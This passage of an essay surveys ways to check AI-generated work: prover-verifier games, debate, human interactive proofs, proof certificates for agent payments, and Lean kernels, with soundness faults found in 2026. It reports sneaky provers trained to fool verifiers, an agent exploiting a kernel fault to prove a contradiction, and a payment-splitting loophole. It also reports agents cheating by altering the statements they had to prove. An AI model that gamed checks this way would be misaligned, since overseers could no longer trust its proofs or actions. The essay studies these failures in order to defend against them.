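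The helpful model still solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by splitting the work between two models. One stays fixed and finds the answer, and the other learns to write a checkable argument for that answer.

Hammond and Adam-Day compared several versions of the game on two tasks. In the first, a small network had to decide whether two graphs with about ten points each were the same apart from the names of their points. Verifiers too weak to do this alone learned to do it almost perfectly by questioning a prover. In the second, GPT-4o-mini judged whether a Python program did what its plain-English description asked. Half the programs contained a small bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Questioning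 the stronger GPT-4o improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone.

### What tests of a learned verifier can miss

Suppose a learned verifier accepts 1% of wrong solutions in a test. A prover can write 500 wrong solutions and check them against its own copy of the verifier. If each has an independent 1% chance of passing, at least one passes with probability 99.3%. Training a prover to fool the verifier is an even more effective way to find wrong solutions that pass. The check for greatest common divisors would reject every false answer, however many the prover tried.

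Kirchner and colleagues ran such attacks by training new sneaky provers against their finished verifiers. When a verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps, except against the verifier from the first round. When it had a thousandth, some attacks kept working until the fourth round of retraining. These results show that fooling the verifiers became harder, but they can't rule it out. Kirchner and colleagues say there is no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover.

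*Trust but Verify* (2026), in which one language model questions another, also doesn't claim formal soundness. It only measures whether the verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. Hammond and Adam-Day likewise warn against treating their method as a guarantee of safety. They also point out that it trains powerful models to mislead weaker ones, a skill the models might be able to use on people.

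A learned verifier can have a guarantee in a narrower setting. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) shows how to learn one that, for most problems from a given distribution, rejects every faulty chain of reasoning, including chains unlike any in its training data. The guarantee assumes, among other things, a finite list of permitted reasoning steps, which ordinary prose does not have.

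### Debates that turn on a few human judgements

Some conclusions depend on human judgement at many points. Suppose an AI system has read 1,000 studies and concludes that most of the relevant ones support a treatment. The count is easy to check, but no program defines which studies are relevant, so someone has to judge each one.

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues later developed *doubly-efficient debate*, which limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. As Hammond and Adam-Day summarise the theorem, a verifier can check any polynomial-time computation with a constant number of human judgements, under suitable assumptions. (Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.)

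In the simplest version, the first system writes out the whole computation, including the judgement it predicts a person would make about each of the 1,000 studies. The second system points to one entry it disputes, and a person judges only that study. The referee settles a dispute between two trainers in much the same way, by repeating a single step. The method works only if at least one of the systems is honest and able to find the false entry.

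A newer proposal, by Chen and colleagues (2026), needs only one prover. Without an opponent to point out the false entry, a person who checked one study at random would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. But according to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), the single-prover protocols need only a few human judgements to catch a wrong claim, whatever a dishonest prover does.

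Both theorems define correctness by the human judgements. If the person is consistently wrong about which studies are relevant, the protocol will certify a wrong conclusion. The experiments so far are also less encouraging than the theorems. Hammond and Adam-Day cite a 2024 comparison in which debate led to better verdicts than a single AI adviser did, but only slightly better ones than the judge reached without help.

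### People who make mistakes

Zhang and colleagues instead make the person the verifier and allow for mistakes. Suppose that a single check, done correctly, passes a false claim with probability at most q, and that the person does each check correctly with probability at least c, whatever the AI system says. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The person keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, and a single failed check ends the review with a rejection. The person accepts once the score reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, even if the AI system adapts its replies to everything the person has asked.

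If someone checks a matrix product by hand with Freivalds' test, so q is 1/2, and makes a mistake in at most one check in 100, then q̄ is 0.505. For δ = 5%, the score has to reach 20. Four passed checks give a score of about 15 and five give about 30, so five are enough. Each additional check gives more protection against false claims but is also another chance to reject a true claim by mistake, so a correct product passes all five with probability at least 0.99⁵, or about 95%. If the person makes a mistake in one check in ten, six passed checks are needed, and the guarantee for a correct product drops to 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

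The method helps only if a single check has a good chance of exposing any false claim. In Zhang and colleagues' main example, an organiser reviews a conference schedule by checking randomly chosen requirements, such as whether a speaker's two sessions avoid overlapping. If one of 100 requirements fails, even a perfect checker needs about 300 random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. The same checker would be certain to find it by checking each requirement once, which takes 100 checks.

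Someone also has to supply the value of c. Zhang and colleagues tested their ideas by having one language model question another about difficult exam questions. For some pairs of models, but not all, answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. No people took part, so nobody yet knows how reliably real users would carry out such checks.

### Certificates for an agent's actions

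AI agents also act, for example by paying invoices or booking flights. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes that an agent attach to an important action a succinct proof that the action complies with a formal policy. The receiving system checks the proof and refuses the action if the check fails.

To make this possible, Gabbay translates logic into arithmetic. Each statement becomes an expression that is zero if the statement is true and positive if it is false:

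- "s equals t" becomes (s − t)².
- "A and B" becomes A + B, which is zero only if both are zero.
- "A or B" becomes A × B, which is zero if at least one of them is.
- A limit on a number becomes 0 if the number respects it and 1 if not.

Suppose a company's policy is that an agent may pay at most £500 unless a manager has approved the payment. Let a be the amount, and let m be 1 with approval and 0 without. Let L(a) be 0 if a is at most 500 and 1 otherwise. The policy "a is at most 500, or m equals 1" becomes

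L(a) × (m − 1)²

| Payment | Approved? | L(a) | (m − 1)² | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £420 | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | complies |
| £800 | no | 1 | 1 | 1 | violates |
| £800 | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | complies |

L is not a polynomial, so a real proof system has to enforce the limit another way, commonly with binary digits. For a payment of £420, the agent supplies the nine digits of 500 − 420 = 80, which are 001010000. The proof shows that the digits, weighted by powers of two, add up to 80 and that each digit b satisfies b(b − 1) = 0. For £800 the difference is −300, which no such digits can produce. A similar check on the payment a rules out negative values.

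The rule for "and" can also fail in proof systems that calculate modulo a prime, as many do. Modulo 101, for instance, 10² + 1² is zero although neither square is. Such a system has to check the two parts separately or combine them with random weights. Gabbay suggests using either a proof system designed for whole numbers or a version of the translation adapted to existing systems.

The finished certificate contains the proof and names the policy, the action and the approved settings of the proof system. Some evidence, such as a document with the manager's signature, can stay private. The equations must then include a check of that signature, because otherwise the agent could set m to 1.

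Gabbay stresses that such a certificate doesn't close the specification gap. Under the policy above, an agent could make an £800 purchase without approval by splitting it into two payments of £400, each with a valid certificate. A limit on the daily total would close this loophole, but the proof would also need a trustworthy record of the day's earlier payments.

The payment system could check a limit this simple itself, by comparing the amount with 500. A proof is useful when the policy depends on data the receiver isn't allowed to see, or on a calculation that takes too long to repeat.

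Most of this is still a proposal. Gabbay has proved that the translation preserves the meaning of the logic, and has worked through small examples such as calculating powers. The paper doesn't describe a working compiler from policies to proofs or measure the computing resources a proof would need. Templates for common policies are also future work. A developer who needs such certificates now could write the policy as an ordinary program and use a zkVM to prove that it ran correctly.

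## 2026: machine-written proofs and the programs that check them

Each self-proving model needs a verifier designed for its task, but a proof assistant can check a proof of almost any precise mathematical statement. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs for the proof assistant Lean that are too long for anyone to read in full. They also found faults in Lean, some of which let it accept false theorems.

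### Statement, proof and kernel

Lean keeps a theorem's statement separate from its proof. Suppose the statement is that some whole number n satisfies n × n = 1,369. A user can run a *tactic*, a program that searches for a proof. The tactic might find 37 and output a *proof term* containing that number and a calculation showing that 37 × 37 = 1,369. Lean's kernel then checks this term against the statement. As *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) explains, the kernel verifies the tactic's output, not the tactic itself. The term can therefore come from a faulty tactic or an untrusted AI system.

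The kernel contains little more than the rules of Lean's logic. Real numbers, primes and most other concepts come from *Mathlib*, a library of about 2.5 million lines. New proofs can use Mathlib's theorems without adding to what the user has to trust, because the kernel has checked those theorems too. Mathlib's definitions do add to it. The kernel checks that a definition is well formed, but it doesn't check that Mathlib's "prime" matches what mathematicians mean by the word.

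An author can also leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean accepts the file with a warning. Authors can add axioms too. Ordinary proofs use at most three standard ones (the axiom of choice and two rules about when things count as equal). A command lists the axioms that any theorem depends on.

These safeguards are enough against honest mistakes. But a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it, and these can change what the word "theorem" does. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with a tool called Comparator. The user gives Comparator a trusted file with the statement, and Comparator processes the untrusted file in a sandbox, which limits what programs in that file can do. According to the tool's page on Reservoir,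 Lean's package index, a theorem that passes has the same statement as in the trusted file, uses only permitted axioms and is accepted by the kernel. This assumes, among other things, that the sandbox is secure and the kernel is correct.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In the summer of 2026 the kernel turned out to have several faults. The release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), dated 22 July, describe one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, so it did not affect checks with Comparator.

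Three days later Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the *Collatz conjecture* that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The disproof contained no "sorry", and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of *nanoda*, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, Rust.

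In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, De Moura (2026) explains that the disproof depended on two unrelated faults. Lean's kernel left out a check in its handling of one complicated kind of definition. The old version of nanoda made that check but left out a different one, and the disproof was built to get past both programs. The problem was not limited to Collatz, because anyone who can prove a contradiction can prove every statement. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. nanoda's developers had already fixed their fault, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof.

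Nobody seems to have believed the result for long. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* calls it a cheeky way to launch Kumar's company, which uses a verified proof checker, and says that everyone who reviewed the file could tell it was a cheat.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found other programming mistakes, which Lean's developers fixed. The search for faults continued in August, and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), released on 14 September, fixed three soundness faults found through adversarial testing with AI. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) adds that OpenAI had reported these three faults, and that an OpenAI agent had used one of them to produce two different proofs of a contradiction.

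Parts of Lean other than the kernel can also fail. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a meaningless "proof" of that theorem with the marks that Lean's editor puts beside checked proofs. The cause was a fault in a basic text-handling function outside the kernel, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

### The dispute over second checkers

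In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, used the Collatz affair to question the value of independent checkers. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. Independent checking also requires Lean to store complete proofs, which takes a lot of memory. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either.

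Paulson prefers smaller kernels. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated definitions, and the Collatz fault was in one of those rules. Isabelle and HOL Light derive such definitions from a few basic axioms. This is laborious, but the work happens outside the kernel, so a mistake in it cannot lead to a contradiction. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to people who care most about soundness, and acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness faults too.

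Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the other mistakes that the search with OpenAI had found. These were faults that people had deliberately looked for, not false theorems that anyone had relied on. Still, they are examples of a second checker catching errors in the first, which Paulson had not seen. De Moura also points out that the Collatz disproof needed a fault in each of two programs. The Lean FRO argues more generally that disagreement between independent kernels exposes faults that neither would catch alone.

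How much a second checker helps depends on how independent it is. Mario Carneiro's kernel *lean4lean* had the same fault as the official kernel because he had modelled the faulty part on it. Running both would have given no extra protection against the Collatz disproof.

Paulson's argument for simpler kernels still holds, and Lean's developers have accepted part of it. They are now simplifying the kernel's logic, partly to make independent checkers easier to write.

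### A checker with a proof of its own

A more thorough remedy is to prove that a checker never accepts a contradiction. Carneiro had been working towards this with lean4lean for years. Joachim Breitner, a developer at the Lean FRO, looked for a quicker way while on leave that summer. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how he asked Claude on 30 July for a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow to be practical. One piece of the work survived, a tool that rebuilds Lean's complicated definitions from a few basic ones and proves that they behave as they should.

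The eventual result was *con-leche*, which de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, calls the first kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. By mid-October, Lean came with four additional kernels (con-leche, nanoda, lean4lean and *con-ron*), and a single command could check a project with all of them.

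"Proved consistent" means that whatever con-leche accepts has a *model* in set theory. A model is a way to read every definition and theorem in an accepted file as a claim about sets, so that all the theorems are true. A contradiction cannot be true, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of one.

This proof has to assume that set theory is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, and *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* notes that Lean's logic has enough arithmetic. So any proof that Lean's logic is consistent must assume something that Lean cannot prove.

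*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) states that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if the standard axioms of set theory remain consistent after adding infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals*. These are infinite sizes so large that the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones never reach them. The standard axioms cannot prove that they exist, but set theorists have studied them for almost a century without finding a contradiction. Bresolin and Mamino also prove that Lean and this extended set theory have the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

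The other assumptions are about software. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a fault in the kernel could in principle have let a wrong proof through. Lean's compiler and runtime could also make con-leche behave differently from the program that Claude proved consistent. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two programs rely on different compilers and runtimes, which are very unlikely to share a fault.

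### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

A month later con-leche had its first famous case. Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to all complex numbers except 1. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and these are called the *trivial zeros*. The *Riemann hypothesis* states that every other zero has real part 1/2. It gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

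On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the release consisted of a four-page note and the Lean code, without a paper. The code has 17 million lines in 175,187 files, which Lean calls *modules*. Like the referees of the Kepler proof, mathematicians could not check all of it by reading, but this time they had a formal proof from the first day.

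Andrew Sutherland of MIT exported the whole proof as a 61.6-gigabyte file and ran several checkers on the proof that same day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports these results:

| Checker | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | accepted all 175,187 modules | – |
| nanoda | accepted the full export | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
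| con-leche | accepted 1,468,418 declarations | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | accepted all 175,187 modules | – |

Declarations are the individual definitions, theorems and axioms. lean4lean first stopped on five modules because they exceeded its step limit, but accepted them after Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time stopped without a verdict because they did not support one definition in the proof. The con-leche result is from a newer version.

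The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" that the proof is correct. It based this on four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days before the release, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog. Buzzard recommends asking them about any Lean project, particularly one written by AI:

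1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

### Reading the statement

No checker can settle whether the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, so people have to read it. Mathlib's definition is short enough to go through clause by clause:

| Clause in Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
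| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if ζ(s) = 0, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2. |

The third clause excludes the trivial zeros. Without it the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not 1/2. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the clause uses n + 1 to make −2 the first number excluded. Using −2n instead would also exclude s = 0, which would be harmless because ζ(0) is −1/2, not 0.

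The fourth clause is there because every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and the zeta function has none at 1. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that Mathlib's version has the value (γ − log 4π)/2 there, about −0.977, partly because Lean defines 1/0 as 0 (γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577). David Loeffler's formal version of the hypothesis lacked this clause when he first announced it, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value at 1 had been 0, the statement without the clause would have been false for a reason unrelated to Riemann's question. Since the value isn't 0, the statements with and without the clause are equivalent.

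Readers need to check even "1 / 2" carefully, because its meaning in Lean depends on the type of number. Lean rounds down when dividing natural numbers, so 1 / 2 is 0. Here the real part of s is a real number, so Lean uses ordinary division.

The reader also has to trust that `riemannZeta` is the right function. Loeffler and Michael Stoll built it for Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports a proof of Dirichlet's theorem from the same project. This theorem implies that infinitely many primes end in 7. A serious mistake in the definitions would probably have made such proofs impossible. The definition also predates Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have tailored it to the result. Sutherland confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files used for the check were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

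Alpöge's release proves four further theorems. One restates the hypothesis, and three extend it to *Dirichlet L-functions*, a family of functions related to zeta. Their statements were written for the release, so they have not had the years of scrutiny that Mathlib's definition has had. Two of the statements cover only points whose real part is strictly greater than 0. Artificial Wasteland found that changing "greater than" to "at least" would make both false, because some of these functions have zeros with real part exactly 0.

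### Compiling, comparing and rechecking

Compiling a large proof can require an unusually powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine soon ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the code compiled. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people reported that the code compiled and that they got the same exported file.

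Further checks were important because the modules were compiled with Lean 4.33.1, which has the fault that Trail of Bits had found. But nanoda is written in Rust, and Sutherland's instructions for con-leche use a later version of Lean.

Next, someone has to confirm that the code proves the intended theorem and not another one with the same name. The Lean community wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis using only Mathlib. Both Comparator and con-leche confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement exactly.

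The results in the table and Sutherland's finding that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms together settle whether the proof is valid. The checkers nanoda and con-leche ran on the exported file, which contains definitions and proofs but no programs, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with their checks. The table's results for the official kernel and lean4lean come from the compiled modules, but the Lean and Mathlib communities reported the next day that the official kernel had accepted the exported file too. Anyone can download the exported file and repeat the check, though con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory.

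On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all six kernels that come with Lean accepted it, in a run of five hours. (The six are the official kernel, a hardened version of it and the four additional ones.)

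Understanding the proof is taking longer. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, is writing a readable account with the help of several AI systems. By 22 November the draft had 265 pages, but it still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen other statements without fully proving any of them. People can rely on the result without an explanation, as they can with the Jacobian counterexample.

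### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Few theorems have a statement as short and as well studied as Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis. As a warning, Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This version is false in Lean, although it looks right and compiles, because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The correct version requires a, b and c to be positive.

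At least someone would notice this mistake when every attempt at a proof failed. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) contains a deliberate example based on *Goldbach's conjecture*, which implies that every even number n from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes p and q. The misleading version requires p + q − n = 0 instead of p + q = n.

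These are the same in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the condition for n = 20, and for every other even number from 6 upwards. All six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the formal statement is true. Of the 999,998 even numbers Karazoupis tested, 3 + 3 was the correct sum only for 6. Comparator does not help if the trusted file itself contains the misleading version.

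Such mistakes are common when AI translates mathematics into Lean. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites an earlier project, FormalMATH, in which 60.7% of the statements that compiled failed a later check of their meaning.

Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the advertised theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Buzzard counted around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, but readers may wrongly assume it does when a paper comes with a Lean proof.

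Other statements are too long to check easily. *Finite simple groups* are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Under their classification, each one belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the *sporadic groups*. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. A formal statement of another famous problem, the Hodge conjecture, needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

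Buzzard considers Axiom's proof itself the strongest evidence that the classification is stated correctly. If a definition left out a real group, for example, the list would be incomplete and the theorem false, so no valid proof could exist. But a proof would not reveal an extra entry, because the claim that every finite simple group is on the list stays true even if the list also contains something that doesn't belong there.

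### A correct theorem beside an unchecked paper

A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that OpenAI had fully formalized its Navier–Stokes result in Lean by the time it announced the result on 8 September. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the Lean code with the accompanying paper and finds that the two use different arguments in places. One lemma in the accompanying paper bounds the derivatives of a solution using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem needs five more, so it is weaker.

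They argue that the Lean proof establishes the final theorem but not the written argument or its intermediate results, which still need ordinary review. They don't claim that the paper is wrong.

In a simpler example, they asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead, and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original argument was sound.

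Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose in every case, and that the problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program stops. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but people can still check a particular statement, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis. The mismatch matters to someone who wants to reuse the lemma, but hardly to someone who only wants to use the Navier–Stokes theorem.

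### Whether AI systems will attack the checkers

AI systems are good at finding faults in kernels, so one might secretly exploit a fault instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had seen no agent try this without being explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts that made it look as if one had. Agents in the verified-software projects did cheat, but they changed what they had to prove rather than attacking the checker.

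Max and Thomas, who wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, have a $256 bet. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated proof of a significant result that passes Comparator and survives at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. The flaw can be in Lean or in the statement.

Max expects this because AI companies have good reason to train models on whether Lean accepts their proofs, and reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. Max also thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the faults it reported by looking for them, or whether models found some while trying to cheat in training.

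Thomas also expects models to cheat, but thinks experts would find out in time. An attack on the kernel has to be in the exported file, which experts can safely inspect in many ways. For instance, writing out the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code produces an error at once. Thomas is more worried about small flaws in very large proofs, and admits saying little about misleading statements.

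Proof size is already a problem for independent checkers. De Moura mentions one Lean project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of running external kernels does not scale that far. The Lean FRO is working on more compact exports and on checkers that recheck only what has changed.
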